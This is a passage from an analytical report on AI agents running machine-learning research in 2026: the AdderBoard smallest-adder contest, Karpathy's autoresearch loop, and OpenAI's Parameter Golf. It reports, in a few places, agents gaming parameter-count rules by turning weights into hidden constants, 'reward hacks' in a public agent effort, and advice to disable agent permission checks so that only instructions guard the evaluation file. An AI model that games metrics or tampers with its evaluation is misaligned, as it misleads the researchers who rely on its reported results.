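Later that year, agents took less conventional approaches. *Infinity Machine* (2026), published in October, describes an agent that was given only the leaderboard's rules and designed a five-parameter adder in eight minutes, for $1.05. By November, Papailiopoulos (2026) had agents writing small modules, including a calculator, directly into the weights of an existing language model, as described in *Weight-Space Micromachines*.

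### One run per agent

Addition Under Pressure showed that a coding agent could start from a written goal, run its own experiments and return a trained model that met the target. This is useful even if the model is far from the smallest possible. Papailiopoulos was most interested in the quick first answer, which can show whether a question is worth pursuing before a student spends any time on it.

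The experiment cannot rank the two agents, because each had only one run. On a second run of the same prompt, Claude Code might have tried pair tokens and Codex might have shrunk a standard design. The agents also differ in both model and harness, so even a consistent gap would not show whether the model or the harness caused it.

The random seed can also determine whether a model learns to add. At 75 parameters, Zarechnev's model learned with only about one seed in ten. At that rate, an agent that tried a size once would wrongly reject it 90 per cent of the time, and it would need 29 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. After Zarechnev gave the model more practice with carries and phased this out on a fixed schedule, all three seeds tested at 74 parameters succeeded. Success rates may be quite different for models as large as the agents', but unlucky seeds could also produce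 a threshold like the one Claude Code reported. A log with several seeds at each width would show whether the smaller models could not add or had failed only because of the seeds used.

An idea that fails once may also work later. Normalisation weights keep the numbers inside a model at a workable scale. Zarechnev found that sharing one set of these weights across the whole model ruined accuracy at a width of 6 but worked at a width of 5. A keep-or-discard loop that permanently discarded the idea after the first failure would never have found the smaller model.

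The people who posted smaller models are not a fair human baseline either. They knew from the start that 1,644 parameters were enough, they could read one another's solutions, and only the successful attempts became public. Several of them, including Havinga and Zarechnev, used coding agents themselves.

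## February to summer 2026: a public leaderboard for the smallest adding model

After the first two agent runs, Papailiopoulos turned the task into a public contest called AdderBoard. Anyone could enter a transformer that met the same 99 per cent threshold, and the entry with the fewest parameters ranked first. By April 2026, the smallest trained model had 62 parameters, down from Claude Code's original 6,080, and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Most entries list their methods, so readers can work out how entrants reduced the parameter count.

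### The rules and what they leave free

AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-coded models separately. A learning algorithm finds the parameters of a trained model, and that algorithm must also be able to work on other models and data. The designer of a hand-coded model, such as Litzenberger's, sets its parameters.

Every model needs at least one attention layer, because without attention it would be a different kind of network. This excludes Liu's 181-parameter model, which used a short convolution instead. The model must also write its answer one digit at a time, as in the original prompt. Carries must pass through the digits it has written, because a variable in the surrounding program that stored the carry would do the hardest part of the addition for the model. For the same reason, the surrounding program may not line up digits or contain any other addition logic. Papailiopoulos's test is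 that the same code should be able to run a different task when given different weights.

All entrants face the same 10,000 random sums, generated from a fixed, public seed. Models this small can't realistically memorise them, because the answers contain more than 300,000 bits of information and 62 ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only 1,984. The test program also includes ten edge cases with extreme values and very long chains of carries. Failing all ten would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so they can expose a flaw but are too few to push a good score below 99 per cent.

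The count covers unique parameters, so a number that the model uses in five places counts once. Learned positional encodings count but fixed ones do not, a convention from the original transformer paper. Numerical precision does not affect the count either, so a 64-bit number counts as one parameter even though it holds twice as many bits as a 32-bit one. At least two of the hand-coded entries depend on 64-bit arithmetic. The count also leaves out the designer's choices about how many layers to use, which parameters are zero, and which parameters share a value. Each of these choices can contain knowledge about addition that the model would otherwise have to store.

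### How the trained models shrank

Many of the early reductions used low-rank factors, which replace a grid of numbers with the product of two smaller grids. A 7 × 14 grid has 98 numbers, but a 7 × 3 grid and a 3 × 14 grid, which multiply to give the same shape, have only 21 + 42 = 63. The product cannot reproduce every possible 7 × 14 grid, so this works only if the model doesn't need the missing ones. Five trained entries between 512 and 262 parameters list factors of this size (rank 3).

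Later entries relied more on weight tying, which uses the same grid for several purposes. Attention normally uses four separate grids for queries (what a position looks for), keys (what other positions offer for matching), values (what they pass on) and the output. The entrant tbukic submitted a series of models with a width of 3, in which each of these grids has 12 numbers. Readers can work out the full parameter breakdown from the sizes on the leaderboard, starting with a similar 122-parameter model by another entrant, staghado.

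| Total | Token table | Attention | Feedforward | Normalisation | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 30 | 48 | 27 | 17 | Starting design |
| 101 | 30 | 36 | 18 | 17 | One grid for queries and output, smaller feedforward layer |
| 89 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 17 | One grid for keys and values |
| 83 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 11 | Shared normalisation weights |
| 62 | 3 | 24 | 18 | 17 | Digits on an arc |

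Placing the digits on an arc, as MicroAdder does, saved the most parameters. It replaces the 30 numbers in the token table with a radius, a starting angle and a step size.

Arranging the digits on an arc also suits addition. If attention gives two digits equal weight, it averages their points, and the midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them. The midpoints of 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 1 and 7 all lie in the direction of 4, so the direction depends only on the sum. The feedforward layer then has to detect whether that sum has reached 10, according to *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about an earlier version of MicroAdder.

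The 62-parameter model went back to separate normalisation weights. Sharing them again would bring the total to 56, but the board listed no such model in April, perhaps because nobody tried it or because it did not train.

### MicroAdder, from 242 parameters to 57

Zarechnev and Claude describe this kind of work step by step in their account of MicroAdder. Their model reached 57 parameters in March 2026, although the board did not yet list that version in April. They started from a design by another entrant, JackCai, that had 242 parameters, a width of 6 and two attention heads (separate sets of attention weights that work side by side). Over nine sessions they made twelve reductions, and after each one the model still got all 10,010 test sums right.

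| Parameters | Changes |
|---|---|
| 242 to 203 | A formula for digit positions, low-rank attention output |
| 203 to 170 | One grid for queries and keys, two numbers per digit instead of three |
| 170 to 133 | Width 5 instead of 6, one head instead of two, digits on an arc, smaller vocabulary |
| 133 to 100 | Rank-1 attention output, no added constants in the feedforward layer |
| 100 to 74 | Shared normalisation, one grid for values and output, fewer position parameters |
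| 74 to 67 | Fixed digit positions, smaller query grid |
| 67 to 57 | The output grid also replaces half the feedforward layer |

When queries and keys share one grid, position A matches position B exactly as strongly as B matches A. This is a problem because carries travel in only one direction. MicroAdder breaks the symmetry by rotating the queries by a single learned angle, which adds one parameter. The idea came from a hand-coded entry.

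Several reductions came from inspecting a trained model. At one stage the digits lay on an ellipse whose two radii had become equal to within 0.5 per cent during training, so one radius was enough. One row of the query grid had shrunk almost to zero, so it was removed. Inspection was sometimes misleading, though. The value and output grids looked so different that tying them seemed hopeless, but the tied model trained successfully by finding another solution.

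Besides shared normalisation, two other ideas had failed in a larger model but worked in the smaller ones. At 170 parameters, a rank-1 attention output cut accuracy to 0.08 per cent, and tying the value and output grids produced 94 per cent errors. Zarechnev concludes that every assumption needs to be tested again at each size. However, the step from 170 to 133 parameters changed the width, the number of heads, the vocabulary and the token table all at once, so size may not be the reason.

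Zarechnev also had to change the training schedule. At first, the extra practice with carries stopped whenever token accuracy passed 90 per cent. Accuracy then fell, which brought the practice back, and the cycle repeated. A schedule based only on the number of training steps ended the oscillation. At 74 parameters, all three seeds succeeded, but that result would still be plausible if the true success rate were 40 per cent. For the final 57-parameter model, Zarechnev's repository lists a single successful seed. It also describes the paper as a weekend project, "not a real scientific paper".

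That caution is fair. The paper first states that a one-layer model cannot pass carries through its earlier output, and later reports that the 57-parameter version does this. Part of the reduction from 74 to 67 parameters is also less impressive than it looks. The larger model learned a radius of 3.56 and a slope of 0.17 for its digit positions. For the smaller one, the designers rounded these trained values to 3.5 and 0.15 and fixed them in the architecture, so they no longer count as parameters.

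### How ten parameters can be enough

Hand-coded models rely even more on positional information that adds no parameters. In a rotary positional encoding (RoPE), the model turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so how well they match depends on the distance between them. If the input is ten digits, a separator and ten more digits, digits with the same place value are 11 positions apart. When the angle has a period of 11, meaning it completes a full turn every 11 positions, these digits have the same angle and one query can match both. The three smallest hand-coded models on the April board use a period of 19 for a layout where these digits are 19 positions apart. The period does not count as a parameter.

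*Infinity Machine* describes the five-parameter adder that an agent designed in October. The adder uses a fixed encoding with a period of 11. One attention head averages the current pair of digits. The other looks at the previous column and subtracts the digit the model wrote there from the sum of the column's two digits. In 457 + 248 = 705, the units give 15 − 5 = 10, the tens give 9 − 0 = 9, and the hundreds give 6 − 7 = −1. The result is always 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not, so one threshold separates the two cases.

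The digits lie 36 degrees apart on a circle, so a total of 15 points in the same direction as 5 and the model never has to subtract ten. Its five parameters are the angle between digits, the carry threshold, a scaling factor, and two numbers that control how sharply the attention and the carry test respond. The model got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test seeds. With random values in place of those parameters, it got none right.

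### Why training needs more

A hand-coded model can use a very sharp threshold, but such a threshold is hard to learn through training because moving it slightly changes almost no answers. With a gentler threshold, small changes show which direction improves the answers, but the threshold is less exact. Tying also makes training harder, because a change that helps a grid in one job may harm it in another.

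In roughly the first 20,000 steps of training, MicroAdder learned to predict 50 to 70 per cent of tokens but got almost no complete sums right. Its accuracy on complete sums then jumped above 90 per cent within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this kind of sudden shift from memorising examples to applying a general rule "grokking". An agent that stopped the run early because complete sums weren't improving would have discarded a working design.

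Zarechnev calculates that a trained model needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-coded one, by comparing a trained model with 57 parameters to a hand-coded one with 40. The ratio is 5.7 if the comparison uses the 10-parameter hand-coded model on the April leaderboard instead. This larger ratio overstates the difficulty of training, because the hand-coded models shrank partly by making fuller use of the rules for counting parameters.

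Writing weights by hand is no longer limited to toy models. *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026) describes an agent that wrote exact addition circuits into two existing language models without training them. All ten of its official sessions scored 100 per cent at every number length in a sealed test. The agent also reported a limit, a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9. Even a run of five occurs in fewer than one in 15,000 random 10-digit sums, so a random test of AdderBoard's size would probably miss it.

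### Who did the work

In April, AdderBoard's "Built with" column listed an AI tool for 12 of the 19 trained entries, including the seven smallest. It listed one for only 7 of the 21 hand-coded entries, and for none of the six smallest. This may mean that agents were better at running many experiments and people were better at deriving a compact solution.

The evidence for this is thin. Six of the seven smallest trained models came from one person, tbukic, so they reveal little about agents in general. An empty box in the column doesn't rule out help from AI. The box is empty for the 36-parameter model, although *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* mentions boilerplate code from the programming assistant Copilot. The column also doesn't show who had each idea. Zarechnev credits Claude as co-author but does not say which of them came up with each of the twelve reductions.

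By October, an agent working only from the rules had produced a smaller hand-coded model than any on the April board. But encodings with a period of 11 had been on the public board for months, and the training text of the agent's language model may have included them. The design is therefore good evidence that an agent can assemble a compact solution quickly, but weaker evidence that it invented the parts.

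### What a falling count measures

The trained models are the best evidence of research ability. Building them required forming an idea, training a model and finding out why it failed. Tying and factorisation, two of the methods used, also apply to large models. But some of the lessons did not last. Papailiopoulos lists a "parameter cliff at ~800" that several researchers observed, but the same page also lists trained models less than a tenth that size. The cliff came from the recipes in use at the time, as did Claude Code's threshold at a width of 16.

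Much of the later progress came from fitting the model to this one problem. A period of 11 builds in the length of the numbers, and a circle divided into ten builds in the decimal system. Neither helps a model that has to do anything else. Liu admits that the convolution model may be overfitted to addition, but argues that the design could be useful for simple physical motion, which has a similar local structure. Testing that claim would take a separate experiment, not just a lower parameter count.

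Below about ten parameters, the contest became largely about how to count them. *TinyAdder* has nine parameters and pushes the rules, according to a comment in its own code. It shares values aggressively and uses a standard function to generate sequences such as 0, 1, 2, which would otherwise need a parameter for each number. Alex Litzenberger, who designed the 36-parameter model, had warned that allowing both techniques would make the count "almost arbitrarily small". In October, *Infinity Machine* gave the board's best as 6 parameters, a disputed count, or 10 under strict counting.

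The agents in *Infinity Machine* soon took this further. In the session after the five-parameter design, they took two and a half minutes to report a model with one parameter. They had rewritten the other four as constants in the program, which left the calculation unchanged. They disclosed this and noted that a reviewer might see the constants as "weights hidden in the architecture". A stricter counter restored the total to five. These constants are hard to distinguish in principle from the radius that MicroAdder fixed at 3.5, except that AdderBoard exempts positional encodings by convention.

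### A contest with stricter counting

The investment firm Paradigm later ran a similar competition and closed some of these gaps. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the same task and accuracy threshold, but the organiser's own program generates the answer, so an entrant cannot hide a carry in the generation loop. Each entrant supplies one file with the model and the code that converts numbers to tokens and back. Automatic checks verify that the model uses attention and that later tokens cannot influence earlier predictions. The parameter count includes frozen parameters and most other stored arrays of numbers, so a positional table saved with the model now counts. The earlier submission wins a tie, and entrants may submit only once every ten minutes.

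The published checks still have gaps. The parameter count covers stored arrays, so it would miss a constant typed directly into the program, as in the one-parameter model. The conversion code must produce the same tokens each time and stay within size limits, but no listed check tests whether it has already added the numbers. To close these gaps, someone would have to read the code of each promising entry. That is manageable for a few dozen tiny adders, but it became a serious burden in a larger contest that opened in March. Paradigm's list of live challenges in October 2026 did not include the addition contest.

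## March 2026: an agent runs training experiments overnight

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy gave coding agents the job of improving the training of a small language model. His project, autoresearch, lets an agent run five-minute experiments overnight on one graphics processor (GPU). After a two-day run, Karpathy applied the agent's changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11 per cent. Critics replied that the agent was only tuning settings, which search algorithms have done for years.

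### Three files and a loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the project into three files:

- `program.md` holds the instructions, in plain English. The person writes and improves this file.
- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent edits this file and may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` downloads the text, builds the tokenizer and measures BPB on held-out text. It stays the same throughout.

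According to the website vibecodehq, the agent first reads the files, opens a log and trains the unmodified model to get a baseline. This model has eight layers and 50.3 million parameters. The agent then makes one change to `train.py`, saves the new version, trains for five minutes and reads the BPB and peak memory use from the output. It keeps the change only if BPB fell. The agent repeats this loop until a person stops it.

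Every run uses the same vocabulary because the tokenizer is in the fixed file. Karpathy advises people with weaker computers to try a smaller vocabulary and simpler text, but scores on simpler text can't be compared with scores on the original text.

Karpathy tells users to disable the agent's permission checks before starting, so only its instructions keep it from editing the evaluation file.

### Five minutes on one machine

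A larger model usually scores better after the same number of training steps, but each step takes longer. Suppose the current model completes 1,000 steps in five minutes, and adding a layer makes each step take 25 per cent longer. The new model completes only 800 steps in that time, and the agent keeps the layer only if the new model scores better after 800 steps than the old one did after 1,000. The agent can apply the same rule to unrelated changes, such as a new optimizer or a different batch size.

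The rule also ties every result to the hardware. On a GPU a quarter as fast, the choice in this example is between 250 and 200 steps. The loss is still falling steeply then, so losing 50 steps may hurt the score more than the layer helps it. The New Guard, a website that ran 127 experiments on a laptop GPU, found that every "smart" technique made the score worse and only making the model faster helped. The technology site VentureBeat describes a similar difference in a network of 35 agents. Agents with H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, found aggressive learning rates, while those on laptops without a GPU worked on starting values and normalisation.

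Even the starting score varies. It was 0.9979 in Karpathy's overnight run, but in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) report about 0.991 for his default settings on an H200, a newer GPU. The difference, which may come partly from software, is a quarter as large as the agent's improvement that night.

### What the agent changed

VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 experiments overnight and lowered BPB from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The agent had a head start because it first applied changes that had worked in an earlier session, including a smaller batch and a ninth layer.

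The two-day run used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model from nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training language models cheaply. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours on one GPU, so this version must have used shorter runs or several GPUs. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) lists the larger improvements Karpathy named, which fall into three kinds.

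| Kind of change | What the agent changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired oversight | Added a missing multiplier in attention | Attention concentrates on the best matches |
| Repaired oversight | Added regularisation to the value embeddings | Limits extra token tables that had no restraint |
| Tuning | AdamW's "beta" settings | Sets how long the optimizer remembers earlier steps |
| Tuning | Weight-decay schedule | Sets how strongly training shrinks the parameters over time |
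| Tuning | Initialisation | Sets the scale of the random starting values |
| Architecture | Widened banded attention | Some layers can look further back in the text |

The missing multiplier is a good example of an oversight. Without it, attention was spread too thinly. Nanochat normalises queries and keys, which limits the range of their match scores. Attention exponentiates these scores to get weights, so a score that is higher by 1 gets *e* ≈ 2.7 times the weight. If a multiplier doubles all the scores, that difference becomes 2 and the better match gets about 7.4 times the weight.

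The architectural change is the least impressive of the three kinds, because the width of the attention band was already a setting in the program. Nothing on the list is a new mechanism, and Karpathy called the improvements real but not novel research. He had missed them when tuning the same program by hand, despite about two decades of experience training neural networks.

### The nanochat leaderboard

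The changes could have worked only on the 12-layer model or only on its validation text. Nanochat's public leaderboard tested both possibilities. It records how long a machine with eight H100s takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to *nanochat*, training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, and matching it in early March 2026 cost about $48.

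| Entry | Main change | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 24-layer baseline | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | Faster, less precise arithmetic | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | Batch twice as large | 2.76 | 5% |
| Early March | Different training text | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | The agent's changes | 1.80 | 11% |
| 14 March | More changes from autoresearch | 1.65 | 8% |

The last row comes from RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project, and is less certain than the others.

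nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes give enough detail to check the 11 per cent. For the 9 March entry, Karpathy used the same 24-layer set-up as in the previous one but trained on 8.4 per cent less text per parameter. If the parameter count stayed the same, this accounts for most of the saving, and slightly faster steps account for the rest. Validation BPB was 0.71808, just below the previous 0.71854, so the new recipe reached the same quality with less training.

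CORE is a noisy score. Karpathy ran the previous recipe seven times and got results from 0.251 to 0.268, with three runs below GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690, up from 0.2571 for the earlier seven. If both recipes are equally noisy, the gap is nearly four times its standard error and is unlikely to be luck. The agent had selected its changes using a different measure, validation loss, on a model half as deep, so the higher CORE score is good evidence that the changes were real improvements.

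The largest reduction in training time on the leaderboard came from switching to a different training dataset. The user ddudek found the dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success. In the public version of autoresearch, the choice of dataset is set in a file that the agent isn't allowed to edit, so an agent following the rules could not have made that change.

### The best of many noisy runs

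The evidence for most of the agent's decisions was much weaker than the evidence for the leaderboard entry. The basic loop trains once with each change and compares the result with the best score so far.

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, so the scores differ only because of seed noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single run has about a 0.7 per cent chance of beating the mean by more than 2.46 standard deviations. The chance that none of the 100 runs does so is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about one half. On average, the best of the 100 runs looks 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 700 looks about 3.1 better.

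Even with only useless changes, the loop would also appear to make steady progress. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the baseline run, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. Over 100 changes, these chances add up to about 4.2 (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101), so the log would show about four accepted improvements. Over 700 changes, it would show about six. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, more than would be expected from luck alone.

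Training again with a fresh seed removes the luck in the winner's score, because the noise in the new run is independent of the noise in the old one. If the change did nothing, its average gain on reruns is zero. If changes have real effects that vary around zero with standard deviation *t*, and the noise has standard deviation *s*, the average share of the winner's apparent gain that remains on reruns is *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²). The gains below are in units of *s*.

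| Spread of real effects | Best of 100, as first measured | Same change, average of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half the noise | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Equal to the noise | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Twice the noise | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Accepting a lucky run also makes the agent more likely to reject later improvements. If luck improved the current best result by 2.5 standard deviations, a change with a real benefit of one standard deviation needs another 1.5 from luck to be accepted. That happens about 7 per cent of the time, so the loop would reject most useful changes of that size. This may contribute to the stalling that researchers later saw in longer runs.

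One improvement that autoresearch recorded was a useless change to the random seed. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure opened, a reader pointed out that the last improvement on Karpathy's published chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had kept the new seed after getting a better score, but neither that seed nor a change to the learning rate at the start of training helped in a later session. Karpathy said "These things are fragile," according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

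Luck cannot explain the whole overnight gain, though. Seed noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.011 to produce a drop of 0.028 BPB in 126 runs by itself. In one of the methods Ferreira and colleagues tested, an agent made changes so small that they did almost nothing. Its best score after almost 300 runs was 0.9904, barely below the starting score of about 0.991. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.011, luck alone should have lowered the best score to about 0.96.

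VentureBeat reports that a GitHub user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation text. Testing with new seeds cannot rule this out, because the text stays the same. The improvement on CORE's separate tests is better evidence that the gains are not limited to that text.

### Older search methods on the same budget

Kahn reports that critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for settings and designs that Google and Microsoft had used for years. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that this matters because an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little beyond the classical tools, which need no language model.

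Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In the Hacker News discussion, he said it differs from hyperparameter tuning because the agent can change code as well as settings, narrow in on a good value instead of sweeping a range, and work without a person in the loop.

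Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods directly, giving each 24 hours of training time on the same task and repeating every search three times. A program collected 14 settings from Karpathy's script, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. The classical methods could change only these settings. One of them, TPE, proposes values that are more common in good past trials than in bad ones. Another, CMA-ES, samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it towards settings that score better.

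In some runs, the language model could only propose values for the 14 settings, and in others it rewrote the training program, as in autoresearch. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and further runs used stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Best BPB, mean of three searches | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
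| Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen 27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen 27B, 14 settings only | 0.9904 | 1% |

With the same 14 settings to choose from, Qwen did much worse than the other methods, even random search. It stayed close to the starting values, which avoided crashes but missed better settings. Letting Qwen edit code helped a great deal, although the classical methods reached a similar score in about a quarter of the training time.

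Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing does not close the gap even with the strongest models they tried. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, whose mean is 0.0002 behind TPE's. The difference is about a tenth of its standard error, so three searches with each method are too few to tell which is better. Still, Opus did not beat TPE, which is much cheaper, even though the comparison favours the language models by leaving out the time they spent writing their replies.

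In another respect, the test put the agents at a disadvantage. They had no tools, so they could not look up papers or inspect a failed run. In each trial, the model received the best program so far and a history of results, and returned a complete new program. Claude Code or Codex can do much more between runs. A person had also narrowed the classical search to sensible ranges, and Karpathy had already decided which numbers to expose as settings.

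That last point is the best support for Karpathy's reply. An agent could find the attention multiplier and the missing regularisation by reading the code, but TPE could not, because they were not among the 14 settings it searched. Karpathy's second argument, the contrast with wasteful sweeps, is weaker. TPE and CMA-ES also use earlier results to choose each trial, so the contrast applies only to simpler methods that don't.

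The best result came from Centaur, which Ferreira and colleagues built to combine the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search and, on about 30 per cent of trials, passes its current state to a language model, which can replace the proposed settings and nearly always does. In one trial the language model rounded a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware, and switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory. CMA-ES learns from the result of every trial, including those where the language model changed the settings.

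With Opus 4.6, Centaur reached 0.9739. With Qwen models, even one with only 0.8 billion parameters, it reached about 0.9765, and its results varied much less between searches than those of CMA-ES alone. But the language model may have contributed less than the hybrid's success suggests. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues analysed in detail, the model chose 32 per cent of the trials and produced 25 per cent of the improvements. When they let Qwen 27B choose 80 per cent of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902.

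A classical optimizer, perhaps with occasional suggestions from a language model, is still the sensible choice for tuning a known list of settings. An agent is more useful when the list may be incomplete.

### A walking robot

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) applied the same style of work to robotics. The task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints to walk over rough ground. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here the reward has several terms, which might, for example, favour forward speed and penalise falling.

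A person set the broad direction, and an agent carried out most of the work over fourteen waves of experiments. It compared versions of the code, diagnosed failures, changed reward terms and started jobs on whichever GPUs were free. It also watched for hung runs, stopped bad ones and decided what to try in the next wave. Autoresearch avoids much of this routine work by using one GPU and runs that end after five minutes.

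The paper presents its contribution as a documented research process. It is a case study of one project, so it can show that an agent can do these jobs, but not whether a classical search or a graduate student would have done better. An agent that edits the reward also changes the number the robot is learning to maximise, so total rewards from before and after the edit are not comparable. Deciding fairly whether to keep or discard a change requires a separate, fixed measure, such as how far the robot walks before it falls.

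### From one agent to a research community

Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to adopt this method. In the version Kahn reports, many agents would tune small models together and move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". Karpathy admits that the laboratories' code is far more complicated than the 630 lines in autoresearch, but calls the rest "just engineering". The two leaderboard entries show one step of this plan working, from 12 layers to 24. Reaching the size of frontier models would take many more steps, and at each one, changes that helped smaller models could stop helping.

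The idea spread beyond model training within days. Willison writes that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web-page templates. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid processed templates 53 per cent faster. The agent ran Liquid's existing test suite as well as the speed test, so it could catch changes that were fast but broke the software.

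Karpathy was less satisfied with how the agents handled problems that were too open-ended, saying in the Hacker News discussion that they seemed "cagy" and "scared." He blamed the lack of novel research about equally on the models' abilities and on people's skill in using them. He had some early success with a "chief scientist" agent that read related papers and wrote a long list of experiments for other agents to run.

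By June, a system from the AI company Recursive had gone well beyond tuning on the same task. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how it ran many lines of research at once and combined the promising ones. Recursive compared it with autoresearch@home, a public effort by several dozen people and hundreds of agents. After removing minor reward hacks from that group's best program, Recursive tested it with ten seeds and measured an average of 0.9372 BPB. Recursive's system reached 0.9109. Both figures come from a B200, a newer GPU than the H100, so neither is directly comparable with Karpathy's 0.9697.

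Recursive's best programs changed the architecture as well as the settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text, and others came from additional training objectives and changes to attention. In a second test, the system improved a plain transformer's score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public group's best. Recursive cautions that the underlying language models may already have contained information about many of these techniques, including those the public group had used.

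## March to May 2026: a model-compression contest in which most entrants used agents

In March 2026, OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best language model that would fit into 16 MB, with ten minutes of training on eight H100 GPUs. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them with coding agents, and they lowered the best accepted score from 1.2244 bits per byte to 1.0565. Karpathy's agent had worked alone overnight, whereas agents in this contest could read other entrants' code. Useful ideas therefore spread within days, as did errors that made scores look better than they were.

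### Rules and results

The training and test text came from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The 16,000,000-byte limit covered the trained weights and the training code together, and testing had a separate ten-minute limit. Entrants submitted public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, a retrospective from May, reports more than 2,000 submissions over eight weeks, but OpenAI's official terms set a shorter period, from 18 March to 30 April. Paudel and Sheshappanavar give 1.058 as the best verified score before the deadline and say OpenAI also accepted a 1.057 entry dated 1 May. The deadline fell around midnight in Universal Time, which probably explains that date. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a history by the participant leon2k2k2k, gives the last two records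 more exactly, as 1.0576 and 1.0565.

| Period | Best verified BPB | Main sources of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | 1.224 to 1.12 | Better test procedure, fewer bits per weight |
| 23 March–22 April | 1.12 to 1.064 | Larger vocabulary, reused layers |
| 23–30 April | 1.064 to 1.058 | More adaptation during testing |

Progress was fastest at the start, partly because OpenAI had deliberately kept the baseline simple. The baseline's test cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context. Overlapping the blocks gave each scored token at least 960 tokens of earlier text. This lowered BPB by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total improvement, without changing the model.

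The 14 per cent fall made a clear difference to the text in leon2k2k2k's samples. The baseline soon began repeating a single letter when given the start of a sentence about an estate. A model close to the record wrote a readable clause about the estate's creditors, though neither model could multiply 15 by 13.

### Fewer bits per weight

Training typically uses 16 bits for each weight. Quantization rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. Going from eight bits to six reduces the number of values a weight can take from 256 to 64, but it lets 16 million bytes hold 21.3 million weights instead of 16 million. (Ordinary file compression makes room for more in both cases.) Entrants who made this change freed about 4 MB, which they used for two extra layers and wider feedforward layers.

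Rounding makes a model less accurate. The page *naive baseline* gives the starting model's score as 1.2172 before rounding and 1.2244 after. Entrants had two main ways to limit this loss of accuracy. One was to simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learned to work with rounded weights. The other was GPTQ, which rounds the weights after training and adjusts the ones it hasn't rounded yet to cancel the error.

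For example, suppose two weights are both 0.36, their inputs are always equal, and the format allows only multiples of 0.1. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple gives a total of 0.8 instead of 0.72. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.4, 0.04 too high, and lowers the second to 0.32 before rounding it to 0.3. The total is then 0.7, which is much closer.

Entries that restricted each weight to only two or three values scored worse on average. Six bits seems to have been a good compromise for this size limit, though another limit might favour a different precision.

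### Running the same layers again

The file has to store each layer only once, even if the model uses it several times. Later record models had 11 layers and ran layers 3, 4 and 5 three times in a row, which gave them 17 processing steps from 11 stored layers. AdderBoard's entrants similarly saved parameters by using one grid of numbers for several purposes.

Reused layers still take time to run. If the time a training step takes is proportional to the number of layers it runs, a model that runs 17 layers completes only 65 per cent as many training steps in ten minutes as one that runs 11. Entrants therefore trained without the loop for the first 35 per cent of the time, which raises that figure to 77 per cent.

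OpenAI credits the entrant msisovic with the first accepted record that made reused layers work. How much they helped is less clear. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that entries with reused layers scored 0.079 BPB better on average than entries without them. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, however, those with reused layers scored slightly worse on average.

The first comparison is misleading because reuse became common late, so entries with it usually had the earlier improvements too. The second is fairer but still compares entries that differ in many ways. The same problem affects most of the 84 techniques in the analysis, including GPTQ. Only an ablation could show what any one of them contributed.

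### Learning from text already scored

The rules allowed a model to keep learning during the test, a method called test-time training. The program scores a passage, uses it to adjust the model, and then scores the next passage. In the final record-setting entry, the program adapted small add-on grids of weights to each document and reset them when the document ended. It also updated the main weights using documents it had already scored.

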